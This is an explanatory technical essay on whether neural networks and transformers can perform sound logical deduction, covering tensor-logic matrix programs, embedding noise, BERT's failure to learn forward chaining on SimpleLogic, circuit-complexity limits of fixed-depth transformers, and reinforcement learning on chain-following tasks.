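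A hidden layer is necessary in general, even without negation. Suppose the rules are A ← C, D and A ← E, F. A single threshold unit for A would have to be active when C and D are true and when E and F are true, but not when only C and E or only D and F are true. No weights can achieve this, for the same reason as with XOR. The first two cases require the weights of the four inputs to total at least twice the threshold, and the other two require the same total to be less than that. The ancestor layer avoids this problem because its weights fix the parent facts, so only one condition varies.

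The construction has no variables, so it needs a separate hidden unit for every choice of x, y and z in the second ancestor rule. This takes 64 units for four people and about 7.7 billion for 1,972. But the network can take the parent facts as inputs, with extra units to carry them over to the next pass, so the same weights work for every family tree with the same number of people.

The matrix form also predates Domingos. Sato (2016), in *A Linear Algebraic Approach to Datalog Evaluation*, used nearly the same update, with min(1, x) in place of H, and showed that one matrix inversion can replace all the passes. For a small enough number ε,

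(I − εP)⁻¹εP = εP + ε²P² + ε³P³ + …

and an entry is positive exactly where a chain of parents connects the two people. With ε = ½, the entries for Alice are ½ for Bob, ¼ for Carol and ⅛ for Dave. Longer chains then give smaller numbers instead of requiring more passes. In Sato's experiments the method ran 10 to 10,000 times faster than conventional logic systems when the data was not sparse. *A tensorized logic programming language for large-scale data* (2019) also defined "and" as a sum of products over shared indices. Domingos's proposal is broader: a programming language whose only construct is the tensor equation, in which a programmer can write both Datalog rules and a transformer.

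### A genealogy of 1,972 people

In *Implementing Tensor Logic*, Shah and Zadrozny (2026) ran the ancestor equation on a biblical genealogy with 1,972 people and 1,727 parent links. The first pass added 1,414 ancestor pairs. After 74 passes there were no more pairs to add, and the total was 33,945. The number of passes fits the roughly 76 generations from Adam to Jesus in the Gospel of Luke.

Shah and Zadrozny checked that the result contained every parent link, that a further pass added nothing, and that nobody was their own ancestor. These checks would catch missing pairs but not most false ones. If someone listed all 1,972 people with parents before children and marked each person as an ancestor of everyone later in the list, the resulting matrix would pass all three checks. They also compared some lineages with Genesis, but the assurance that there are no false pairs comes from the soundness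 argument, which applies to any family tree.

Each pass extends the known chains by one link, so longer chains need more passes, and a network with a fixed number of layers can't follow chains of every length this way. The rule "an ancestor of an ancestor is an ancestor" gives H(A + AA) instead, and each pass then doubles the length of the chains covered. Seven passes would have found all 33,945 pairs. Both factors of the product AA depend on the input, as in attention. Rules with several conditions probably have no general shortcut like this. Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda point out that deciding what follows from such rules is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, and computer scientists doubt that parallel computation can greatly speed up these problems.

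### Facts superposed in embedding space

A matrix with a row and a column for every object becomes very large, so Domingos also proposes reasoning with embeddings, which represent each object by a vector of D numbers. In the first case, the embeddings are random vectors of length 1. A set is stored as the sum of its members' embeddings, and the test for whether Bob is in the set is the inner product of that sum with Bob's embedding. Bob's own embedding contributes 1 if he is a member. Every other member contributes a small random number, because random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. For a set of N objects, these small numbers add up to noise with a standard deviation of about √(N/D). Domingos puts the cut-off for membership at ½.

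With 100 objects in the set, and noise that follows a normal distribution, the chance of a wrong answer is:

| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.5 | 16% |
| 1,600 | 0.25 | 2.3% |
| 6,400 | 0.125 | 0.003% |

Even an error rate of 0.003% matters in deduction. The 1,972 people in the genealogy form about 3.9 million ordered pairs, so that rate would produce about 120 wrong entries, and the next pass would use them as premises.

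Relations work in a similar way. Each fact R(x, y) becomes the matrix of all products of an entry of x's embedding with an entry of y's, and the sum of these matrices stores the whole relation. The score for a queried pair (a, b) is the sum, over all stored facts, of

(inner product of x and a) × (inner product of y and b).

A fact that shares an object with the query causes much more noise than an unrelated one, because one of its two factors is exactly 1. Adam has 821 descendants in the genealogy, so with random embeddings of 1,000 dimensions, the noise in a question about Adam would have a standard deviation of about 0.92. For someone with no recorded ancestors, the answer to "Is Adam an ancestor?" would wrongly be yes about 29% of the time. Using 1,972 dimensions and giving each person a vector with a single 1 in a different place would remove the error but reproduce the original matrix.

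To apply a rule, Domingos multiplies the embedded relations the same way as the Boolean ones. Noise can build up over several steps, so he suggests extracting the facts at intervals, applying the cut-off and embedding them again. This removes small deviations, but a false fact that has crossed the cut-off is embedded again with a value of 1.

### The zero-temperature setting

Learned embeddings place similar objects close together, which lets a system guess that what is true of one object is also true of similar ones. Such guesses are useful but not deductive. Domingos controls them by dividing the result of each equation by a temperature T and then applying the sigmoid function. At a high temperature, similar objects share conclusions. Setting T to 0 is meant to stop this by treating each object as similar only to itself. Domingos calls the reasoning "purely deductive" at zero temperature,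 and "immune to hallucinations" when the temperature is low enough.

Lowering the temperature cannot guarantee this by itself. As T approaches 0, the sigmoid becomes a step function with its cut-off at 0, so a similarity of 0.3 becomes 1 instead of 0. Moving the cut-off to ½ corrects this for a single similarity of 0.3, but several similarities can still add up to more than ½. If Dave's embedding has an inner product of 0.3 with both Bob's and Carol's, his score for membership in the set {Bob, Carol} is 0.6, and the system will count him as a member however low the temperature is.

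According to *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026), the zero-temperature claim requires each object to be similar only to itself, which means the embeddings all have length 1 and are exactly perpendicular. A space of D dimensions can contain at most D such vectors, so they amount to one coordinate per object, possibly rotated. Rocha and colleagues accept that zero-temperature tensor logic is exact on a fixed set of objects, but acknowledge that this exactness depends on training having produced nearly perpendicular embeddings.

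Membership tests can be exact even if embeddings are only nearly perpendicular. If the inner product of any two different embeddings is at most δ in absolute value, the noise in a set of N objects is at most Nδ, and no membership test can fail as long as Nδ is below ½. For 100 objects, this requires δ to be below 0.005. The "sound reasoning in embedding space" described in the abstract of *Tensor logic* is therefore exact for embeddings that have been checked against this bound. For unchecked random embeddings, it holds only with high probability, and Domingos mentions "a small probability of error" when discussing how to scale the method up.

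### Results with learned embeddings

Shah and Zadrozny also trained embeddings of 256 dimensions on FB15k-237, a collection of facts about 14,541 entities and 237 relations. The embeddings of that many entities can't all be perpendicular in 256 dimensions. The system receives one entity and a relation, and ranks all the entities as possible answers. The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. Correct answers at ranks 1, 2 and 10 would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53. Other answers known to be true don't count against the system.

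| | Ordinary queries | Two-step queries |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.3068 | 0.3346 |
| Correct answer ranked first | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| Correct answer in the top ten | 47.7% | 52.2% |

Shah and Zadrozny cite a mean reciprocal rank of 0.478 for a leading method on ordinary queries, and say they wanted to validate the construction rather than set a record. The answers to these queries are facts that are missing from the training data and need not follow from it, so the queries mainly test guessing.

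The two-step queries come closer to deduction. Shah and Zadrozny looked for cases where one relation leads from a to b, another from b to c, and a third directly from a to c. They removed the direct link from the training data, kept the other two, and had the system find c by multiplying a's embedding by the matrices of the first two relations. Multiplying the original Boolean matrices would therefore have put c among the answers in all 1,000 test cases, possibly along with other entities. The embedded version ranked c in the top ten in only about half of them. In a smaller experiment with 245 capitals, the system had learned only which country each capital belongs to and which region each country is in. It named the right region for all seven cities reported. Neither experiment tests the zero-temperature claim, because the systems ranked answers by score instead of deriving them with a cut-off.

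### What Datalog and its equations leave out

Datalog covers only a small part of first-order logic, the standard logic of "for every x" and "there is an x". A Datalog program can't state that Alice or Bob is Carol's parent without saying which. Its rules also can't conclude that everyone has a parent, since that would require people the program doesn't name. The argument by cases that the bounds of Logical Neural Networks could not handle starts from "P or Q", which a Datalog program can't take as a premise. These restrictions keep the set of possible conclusions finite and let forward chaining finish in polynomial time, whereas no program can decide every question of first-order logic. Full logic programming adds function symbols, such as "the mother of x", which can build infinitely many terms from a single name. For that case, Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda prove only that networks can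 approximate the results under certain conditions.

New objects are a problem even within Datalog. The ancestor equation is the same for any number of people, but the size of the matrices depends on how many there are. As Rocha and colleagues note, a new entity needs a new index, so the layer with weights I + P has to grow whenever a person is added.

People also supplied the rules in all of these examples. The genealogy experiment involved no training, and in the two-step queries Shah and Zadrozny told the system which relations to chain. Domingos points out, however, that gradient training can adjust the tensors inside a fixed set of equations, and that other programs can induce Datalog rules from examples.

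## A transformer that could hold the rules but did not learn them

In the matrix programs, people translated the rules into weights or equations. A language model has to read rules as text and learn from examples how to apply them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tried both approaches on the language model BERT in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. BERT solved every problem when they set its weights by hand, but when they trained it, it did well only on problems from the random generator that had produced its training data.

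### From RuleTaker to SimpleLogic

The study was a response to a more optimistic one. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained transformers called RuleTakers on short passages of facts and rules in simple English. In one passage, Bob is big, big people are rough and all rough people are green, and the model has to classify the statement that Bob is green as true or false. Statements that don't follow from the passage count as false.

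After training on proofs of up to three steps, the model scored 97.6% on five-step proofs. When trained only on proofs of up to two steps, it scored 37.2% on five-step proofs, which is worse than guessing. It also scored above 90% on five of six variants of two rule sets that other people had written. Clark and colleagues left open whether this was reasoning, but concluded that transformers can reliably reproduce the answers of a formal reasoner.

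Most of their test problems came from the same program as the training problems, so any quirk of that program would have helped in both. Zhang and colleagues designed SimpleLogic, a small family of problems, to check for this. Each problem has:

- 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, all applied to one person, Alice
- at least one fact, such as "Alice is shiny"
- up to four times as many rules as adjectives, each with one to three conditions
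- a question about one adjective, which takes at most six steps to settle

In one problem, the facts are that Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, dozens of rules follow, and the question is whether she is dull. She is, because shiny implies tame, tame implies friendly and friendly implies dull. The rules contain no "not" and no "or", so forward chaining is sound and complete, as it is for Datalog.

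### Forward chaining with constructed weights

BERT reads the whole problem at once, and every position can attend to every other. The version in the study has 12 layers (called blocks above) and answers in a single pass, without writing intermediate steps.

In the constructed network, the first layer turns each rule into a vector with four parts, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. Each part holds a signature, which identifies an adjective, and a truth value, which is 1 if the network has proved that adjective and 0 otherwise. The signatures are random vectors of length 1, chosen so that the inner product of any two is below 0.5. Facts become rules whose conditions are always true, and always-true conditions also fill the empty parts of rules with fewer than three conditions.

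Each later layer performs one step of forward chaining. To find out whether a condition holds, attention compares it with the conclusions of all the rules. The query is the condition's signature followed by ¼. The key is a conclusion's signature followed by its truth value, all multiplied by a large number β. Their inner product is:

- at most 0.75β if the adjectives differ
- β if they match but the conclusion is still unproved
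- 1.25β if they match and the conclusion is proved

When β is large enough, softmax puts nearly all the weight on the highest score. Attention then returns a value of at least 0.8 for a proved condition and at most 0.2 for an unproved one. The signatures are far from perpendicular, but their overlaps don't add up as they did in Domingos's embedding space, because weaker matches get almost no weight.

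The ReLU units then apply the rule. If s is the sum of the three values for the conditions, the conclusion's new truth value is

10[ReLU(s − 2.3) − ReLU(s − 2.4)].

If all three conditions are proved, s is at least 2.4 and the result is exactly 1. If one is missing, s is at most 2.2 and the result is exactly 0. Each layer therefore removes the imprecision that attention introduces, so errors can't build up from step to step.

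A network of n layers can handle proofs of up to n − 2 steps, so this BERT can handle 10. Zhang and colleagues implemented the construction, and it solved all SimpleLogic problems up to that depth. On a longer proof it would run out of layers and wrongly answer "false", but it would never answer "true" when the conclusion doesn't follow.

### What training found

Picking uniformly from all possible problems would make poor training data, because more than 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods. Rule-Priority draws the facts and rules at random and then computes the answer by forward chaining. Label-Priority first decides which adjectives are true and then draws facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem. Each method supplied 560,000 examples, 80,000 for every depth from 0 to 6, including those held back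 for testing.

The table gives the accuracy in per cent at each depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
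| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered Label-Priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

Random guessing would score 50%. The model trained on Rule-Priority scored 57.3% on six-step Label-Priority problems, and the model trained on Label-Priority scored 53.0% on Rule-Priority problems of only two steps. Training on both seemed to fix the problem, but accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues altered Label-Priority slightly so that conclusions tended to have more alternative proofs.

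Forward chaining gives the right answer however the problems were sampled, so a network that had learned it would have scored 100% in every row. The model trained on Label-Priority failed more badly than the one trained on Rule-Priority and could not reliably apply even a single rule. The model trained on Rule-Priority was still 99.3% accurate on two-step problems from Label-Priority, and it may have learned something close to a few steps of real chaining.

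### Counting rules instead of applying them

In this logic, an extra premise can add conclusions but never cancel one, so a problem with more rules is more likely to have "true" as its answer. Among Rule-Priority problems, the answer is "true" for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A program could therefore do better than chance by counting the rules without applying any of them. Having more facts also makes "true" more likely, while longer rules make it less likely because all their conditions have to hold.

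These correlations exist under both sampling methods but differ in strength and shape, so a model that has fitted them on one set of problems will make errors on the other.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT used the rule count by making a balanced version of Rule-Priority, in which about half the answers were "true" at every rule count up to 80. On this version, the original model's accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. A new model trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on six-step Label-Priority problems, up from 57.3%. The rule count was therefore one cause of the failure, but balancing it closed only about a quarter of the gap.

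Removing more cues by discarding examples soon becomes too expensive. Balancing the rule count alone meant generating 5.6 million problems to keep 560,000. Combinations of cues predict the answer better still:

| Problems with | Share of "true" answers | Problems to generate for each one kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| and an average rule length of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

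In the last row, only 0.9% of the answers are "false", so researchers who filter random problems to get a balanced set would have to generate about 56 problems for each one they keep (0.5/0.009). This estimate does not apply if they build problems in which true and false conclusions look alike from the start. Nobody can list all the cues that predict the answer, and some may be too complicated for people to notice. Removing every such cue would also make no sense, because one of them is whether forward chaining reaches the conclusion, so the aim has to be to make the easy cues useless.

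### Single-pass models with better data

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, did build their problems that way. The task was to find the next step on a path from a starting point to a goal in a network of one-way links, which is equivalent to finding a proof when every rule has one condition. A six-layer transformer trained on random networks did badly when the goal was several steps away. The same architecture was nearly perfect on all the test sets when the training data covered every distance evenly and gave shortcuts no advantage.

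A single-pass transformer can therefore learn proof search, at least for very simple rules. But the model trained on distances up to 12 generalized only as far as 14. Training also became harder as the networks being searched grew, and larger models did not solve this.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found a shortcut much like rule counting. Their models had to predict which points in a network of two-way links are connected. A two-layer transformer was almost perfect on random networks but failed on almost every network made of two separate chains. Ye and colleagues trace such failures to a rule of thumb that treats two points as connected if both have many links. They prove, for a simplified transformer, that training favours this shortcut when too many examples have paths longer than the layers can follow. Without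 those examples, an ordinary transformer learned to handle the two chains. Overlong paths can't fully explain BERT's failure, because its layers could follow ten steps and its training problems needed at most six.

Models trained on narrow data still show the same pattern. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), models trained to find the deepest path in trees of one size and depth gave valid answers 99.8% of the time on such trees and 0.0% of the time on trees of other depths.

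### Models that write out their reasoning

Zhang and colleagues expected their conclusion to extend to other neural models. Newer language models differ from their BERT in size and training data, and many write out steps before answering, which often helps models transfer to new problems. The first results were mixed. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) adapted SimpleLogic and counted an answer as correct only if the whole written proof was valid. Although the order of premises has no effect on what follows from them, GPT-4-turbo scored 96.5% on proofs with 12 rules when the rules appeared in the order of the proof, and 76.0% to 84.5% when they appeared in other orders.

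*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (M. Roy et al., 2025) used SimpleLogic-type problems with up to 11 steps. In a second test set, random character strings replaced the adjectives.

| Model | Ordinary words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 65% |
| BERT, trained on problems of up to 7 steps | 71% | 61% |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reason at length before they answer, and GPT-4.1 does not. GPT-5's result shows that a transformer can learn to solve these problems, but the comparison doesn't show why it succeeded, because the models also differ in size and training. With its longer reasoning, GPT-5 took about 91 hours on average to complete a test set, compared with about 10 minutes for BERT. Even a model that solved all 3,600 problems in a set could still have an error rate of almost 0.1%.

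Claude's drop on random strings violates Hitzler and colleagues' requirement that names should not matter to a deductive network. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found one cause of such failures in small transformers. They trained the models to write out forward chaining on problems generated by a method similar to Rule-Priority. The models did well with names from the training data and failed with new ones. During training, the vectors for unused names had become nearly identical, so the models could hardly tell them apart. The models had also learned never to write those names. When the vectors were kept fixed at their random starting values, even the standard architecture could handle new names. Adding an attention operation that copies names from the input improved the results further.

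*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined written reasoning with carefully built data. Each problem offers four conclusions. The generator builds a proof for each, then breaks three of them by removing or changing a premise. All four conclusions share one list of premises, so a model can't use the number of rules to tell which is right. Made-up words replace the adjectives, and the hardest version includes "and", "or", "not" and "for all".

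Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a fairly small language model, by rewarding it only for correct final answers. It reached 90% accuracy at every depth they trained it on, up to 14 in the hardest version. Doubling the depth roughly doubled the training needed for plain if-then rules and multiplied it by six for the hardest version. They conclude that the weakness of language models on long proofs is not fundamental to the transformer.

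The trained models' accuracy still fell to the level of guessing at about three times the training depth, whereas forward chaining would only have needed more steps. Wang and colleagues examined the reasoning behind 1,768 correct answers from one model, which was trained on proofs of up to eight steps. A theorem prover confirmed 94.6% of the intermediate statements the model produced. In 10.6% of the cases, the final answer did not follow from the statements before it, although some of these were valid arguments with steps left out.

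## Following a chain of implications with a fixed number of layers

The BERT with constructed weights used one layer for each step of forward chaining, so it could follow at most ten steps. A layer computes all positions in parallel, so no position can use a result that another is still computing in that layer. Any transformer that answers in a single pass therefore has a fixed number of rounds of computation, however long the problem is.

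One round can do more than one step of deduction, though. If every rule has a single condition and every position can attend to every other, attention can use the same doubling that would have shortened the ancestor program. The position holding "if A then B" looks up the rule that begins with B and combines the two into "if A then C", while all the other positions do the same with their own rules. After ten rounds the combined rules cover 1,024 steps, and after twenty they cover more than a million. It is harder to say whether some fixed number of layers could handle chains of every length.

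### TC0, NC1 and the conjecture between them

Complexity theorists approach this question through circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. One circuit takes inputs of one length, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a whole family of circuits. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Two classes of problems matter here:

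- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. The gates may have any number of inputs, and they include threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1.
- **NC1** contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Each gate has at most two inputs. Doubling the input length adds only a fixed number of levels.

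In both classes, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the size of the input. A threshold gate is a unit with a step function, so TC0 also describes what standard layers with step functions can do when the number of layers stays fixed. TC0 contains many problems, and Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, list integer multiplication, division and sorting among them.

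Theorists have proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in TC0 if it answers in one pass, whatever its weights. Limited precision means that the number of bits in each stored number grows at most logarithmically with the input length. Circuits of constant depth can multiply such numbers, add up many of them and approximate a softmax, so they can compute each layer and therefore a fixed stack of layers.

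The word problem for S5, the group of all rearrangements of five things, probably lies outside TC0, and so is probably out of reach for a fixed number of layers. Imagine five cups in a row and a list of shuffles, each of which rearranges all five. The problem is to decide whether every cup ends up where it started. David Barrington proved in 1986 that this is as hard as any problem in NC1, so if the constant-depth circuits of TC0 could solve it, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

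Most theorists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. In *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (Computational Complexity, 2025), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that nobody can even rule out that TC0 circuits solve every problem in NEXP, a class that allows exponentially long computations, if the circuits for different input lengths need not follow a common pattern. He compares the weights of a trained network to such circuits, since training may find something that no short rule describes. The proved limits concern much weaker circuits. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) improved a ten-year-old bound on how many gates some problems need, but only for circuits with two layers.

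Recent AI mathematics has not settled the matter. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about circuits that add and multiply. Fortnow called it the year's most important complexity result so far, but explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. Circuits that work on true-or-false values may be much more powerful than circuits restricted to algebra.

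### Two chains and a starting point

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, study a task that consists of following one-condition rules. The input lists the links of two separate chains in any order and then names a starting vertex. Each chain has n vertices, and the model has to name the last vertex of the chain that contains the starting one. For example, the links

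8→4, 3→1, 6→2, 5→8, 1→6, 4→7

form the chains 3→1→6→2 and 5→8→4→7. If the starting vertex is 1, the answer is 2. In logical terms, 1→6 is the rule "if 1 then 6", the starting vertex is a fact, and the answer is the last conclusion that follows. A model that knows both chain ends and guesses between them is right half the time.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that no fixed number of layers can solve this task in one pass for every n, provided that TC0 and NC1 differ. They translate the word problem for S5 into a problem about paths, and that problem into the chain task. A direct translation shows the idea:

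1. Draw a column of five points for the starting positions of the cups, and another column after each shuffle. Link each point to the point where the next shuffle moves its cup. This gives five separate paths, one for each cup.
2. Make a copy of the drawing with every link reversed, and link each point in the last column to its twin in the copy. Each path now runs to the last column and back to the position where its cup began.
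3. Because the paths return to known places, the end of cup 2's round trip can be linked to the start of cup 3's, and so on up to cup 5. This leaves two chains, one for cup 1 and one for the other four cups. Extra points at the front of cup 1's chain make the lengths equal.
4. Take position 1 in the last column of the original drawing as the starting vertex. It lies on cup 1's chain exactly when cup 1 ended up in position 1.

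The answer to the chain task therefore shows whether cup 1 returned to its place. Similar chain tasks check the other cups, and an AND gate combines the answers. No link requires combining two shuffles, so a constant-depth circuit can do the whole translation. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve the chain task at every length, TC0 would contain the word problem and would equal NC1.

The theorem covers transformers with standard layers between the attention layers, and models that write a constant number of steps before answering. It shows only that, for each number of layers, there is some chain length and some mix of starting points on which no setting of the weights gets a perfect score. It does not establish how far short the scores fall, or which lengths a given model can handle. The doubling method shows that these lengths could be very long.

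### One layer that writes each vertex

A model with a single attention layer and no standard layers can solve the task if it may write as many steps as it needs. Every vertex and every possible link has its own token, and at each step the model only has to find the link that begins with the last vertex written and write the vertex it leads to.

Ran-Milo and colleagues set the attention weights so that a vertex u gives its highest score to the link that starts at u. The value of a link u→v is a vector with a large number α in the entry for v and 0 everywhere else. In the simplest version, attention omits the softmax and gives the matching link a weight of 1 and everything else 0. The next vertex then gets a score of α and all other tokens get 0. In the example, the model starts from 1, finds 1→6 and writes 6, then finds 6→2 and writes 2. If the surrounding program always picks the most probable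 token, these weights give the right answer for every arrangement of the links.

In principle, written steps add much more than this. Yuan and colleagues cite a proof that a constant-depth transformer can simulate any circuit of T gates in T written steps. The model writes the value of one gate at a time, and each pass looks up that gate's inputs. According to Huang and colleagues, a number of steps proportional to the input length is enough for the hardest problems in NC1, and polynomially many steps are enough for everything that polynomial-size circuits can compute. This includes forward chaining with several conditions per rule, where the doubling trick does not apply.

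These results concern what weights can represent. Even on the chain task, a model can reach the right answer without a sensible method. Ran-Milo and colleagues construct another set of weights that usually steps backward along the chain, occasionally steps forward and almost never switches to the other chain. This model can be made to take arbitrarily many steps before it reaches the correct end, yet it scores nearly as well as the direct method when only the final answer is scored.

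### Reward for the final answer alone

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that when reinforcement learning doesn't reward individual steps, whether it finds the direct method depends on how many training examples start near the end of a chain. In their analysis, the model generates a sequence of vertices and receives a reward of 1 if it stops at the correct end and 0 otherwise. Training then changes the model's weights to make rewarded sequences more probable.

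Suppose that a fixed share c of the examples start within a few links of the end, and that the rest start at least some fixed fraction of the chain's length away. The model then learns to take forward steps. For any ε, the probability of a forward step is at least 1 − ε after a training time of order

n²/(cε²),

whatever the starting points in the test. The model therefore handles longer walks than most of its useful training examples required. The promise applies to each step separately, so an entire walk of n steps needs an ε well below 1/n. Substituting δ/n for ε gives a training time of order n⁴/(cδ²) for a flawless walk with probability of about 1 − δ. This is still polynomial.

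If every training example starts at least, say, a tenth of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour stays nearly the same as at the start of training for a time that grows exponentially with n.

The reason lies in what the reward can reveal. An untrained model often jumps to an unrelated vertex, and after such a jump the symmetry of the task makes both chain ends equally likely. If h is the probability of at least one jump, the chance of finishing correctly is

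(1 − h) × (chance of finishing correctly without a jump) + h/2.

Only the first term rewards good steps. If each step has a 20% chance of a jump, a model that starts three links from the end has at most a 51% chance of getting there without jumping. From 50 links away, the figure is 0.001%. The reward is then almost exactly a coin toss, and a small change in the weights makes no noticeable difference to it.

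The proofs need strong assumptions. The model has one attention layer without a softmax (there is still a softmax at the output), and training changes only the attention weights. Symmetry reduces training to three numbers: the attention weights from a vertex to links that leave it, to links that enter it and to all others. Ran-Milo and colleagues set the value weights by hand, and these already encode the two ends of each link. They also let the model start with a slight preference for forward over backward steps, which represents what a language model learns before reinforcement learning. Training therefore amplifies an existing tendency rather than discovering the rule from nothing. The main results still held in experiments where they trained both sets of weights from small random values.

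They also tested the prediction on language models, using systems of equations in which variables depend on other variables. The reward depended on the final answer and its format. One model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model with three billion parameters. The other had a similar design, but its earlier training consisted of written solutions to simpler problems of the same type. They tested each model at a single high level of complexity, 15 for the first and 20 for the second.

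| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, tested at 15 | Specially pretrained model, tested at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the test level | 52.9% | 43.15% |
| All levels up to the test level | 96.2% | 84.77% |
| All levels up to a lower maximum | 91.6% (maximum 10) | 78.68% (maximum 17) |

Training on easier problems than those in the test worked far better than training on the test level itself. Easy examples still helped substantially in a further experiment that kept the number of levels and the share of the hardest problems the same. But training only on very easy problems failed. The paper says the models trained without easy examples failed entirely. That is too strong for a score of 52.9%, although further training no longer helped.

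Ran-Milo and colleagues also had a language model classify 100 correct solutions by the trained Qwen model to a simpler version of the task, with a single chain of dependencies. It judged that in 98 of them, Qwen traced the chain back from the question and then calculated the values in order. Since the sample contained only correct solutions, it doesn't show what Qwen did when it failed.

Huang and colleagues prove a related result for training on written-out steps. Their transformer has one softmax attention layer followed by a feed-forward network, and it tracks a state through a series of actions, as one would track a cup through the shuffles. How far it generalises depends on the actions. If exactly one action leads from any state to any other, like turning a dial, training on short problems carries over to much longer ones. With rearrangements, many actions can move a cup from place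 2 to place 4, and training carries over only to problems a constant factor longer. The extra possibilities draw attention weight away from the two entries the model needs, the current state and the next action. Repeatedly training the model on its own written solutions, doubling the length each time, extends the range to the maximum that the setup allows. The rearrangement task includes the word problem for S5, so gradient training can produce a solution to a problem that probably lies outside TC0.

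### Whether small errors grow

Yuan and colleagues describe two other barriers, and the first concerns exactness. If a network approximates each step with an error of ε, and a step can magnify differences in its input by a factor L greater than 1, they put the error after k steps at up to Lᵏε. More precisely, the errors from all the steps can add up to

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

With L = 2 and ε = 0.001, this comes to 1.02 after ten steps, which is enough to turn a 0 into a 1. But the formula gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that the error grows.

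Errors don't grow in a procedure that rounds. Each layer of the constructed BERT removes them, even though its ReLU units can magnify differences by a factor of 10. Writing a token also removes errors. The model may compute the next vertex with a slightly inaccurate vector, but once the program picks the token for 6, the next pass receives exactly the same vector for 6 as it would after a perfect calculation.

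Rounding can't repair a wrong token, and small chances of a wrong token do add up. The one-layer construction makes it possible to calculate them. With n = 1,000 there are about four million tokens, counting one for each possible link, and a walk along a whole chain takes 999 steps. If the program samples tokens according to their probabilities, the results depend on α as follows:

| α | Chance of a wrong token at each step | Chance of a flawless walk |
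|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 25 | 0.006% | 95% |
| 30 | 0.00004% | 99.96% |

The error falls exponentially as the weight α rises, so a moderately larger weight makes long walks reliable. Nobody can choose the error rate this freely in a trained model. A model that makes a fatal mistake at 0.1% of its steps, independently, completes 1,000 steps 37% of the time and 10,000 steps 0.005% of the time. It can do better if it notices and corrects mistakes. Yuan and colleagues are right that a low average error can hide rare but serious failures.

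### How much information attention can carry

The other barrier is communication between positions. Each layer allows one round of messages, and a message can contain no more information than the vector that carries it. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a transformer with M layers can pass information along only M positions. Their example is adding two long binary numbers. A carry may travel from the last digit to the first, so they believe a shallow network cannot compute the first digit of the sum.

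Addition is easy for a shallow network because attention can go straight to the place where a carry begins. Suppose the network adds the two bits at each position. If the sum is 2, a carry leaves that position. If it is 0, no carry leaves. If it is 1, the position passes on whatever arrives from the right. A carry therefore arrives at a position if the nearest sum to its right that is not 1 is a 2. In 0111 + 0001, the sums are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The nearest sum to the right of the first digit that is not 1 is the 2, so a carry arrives there and the result is 1000. A fixed number of layers can do this for numbers of any length if the precision is high enough to tell the positions apart. This also refutes the survey's statement that fixed-depth transformers cannot add numbers with many digits, although trained models may still fail to find the method.

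The survey's second example is a comparison of two identical strings separated by a long filler text. Attention can link each symbol in the second string directly to its counterpart in the first, without passing through the filler, and another layer can check for mismatches. No single position has to store the whole first string, which would not fit in one vector if it were long enough.

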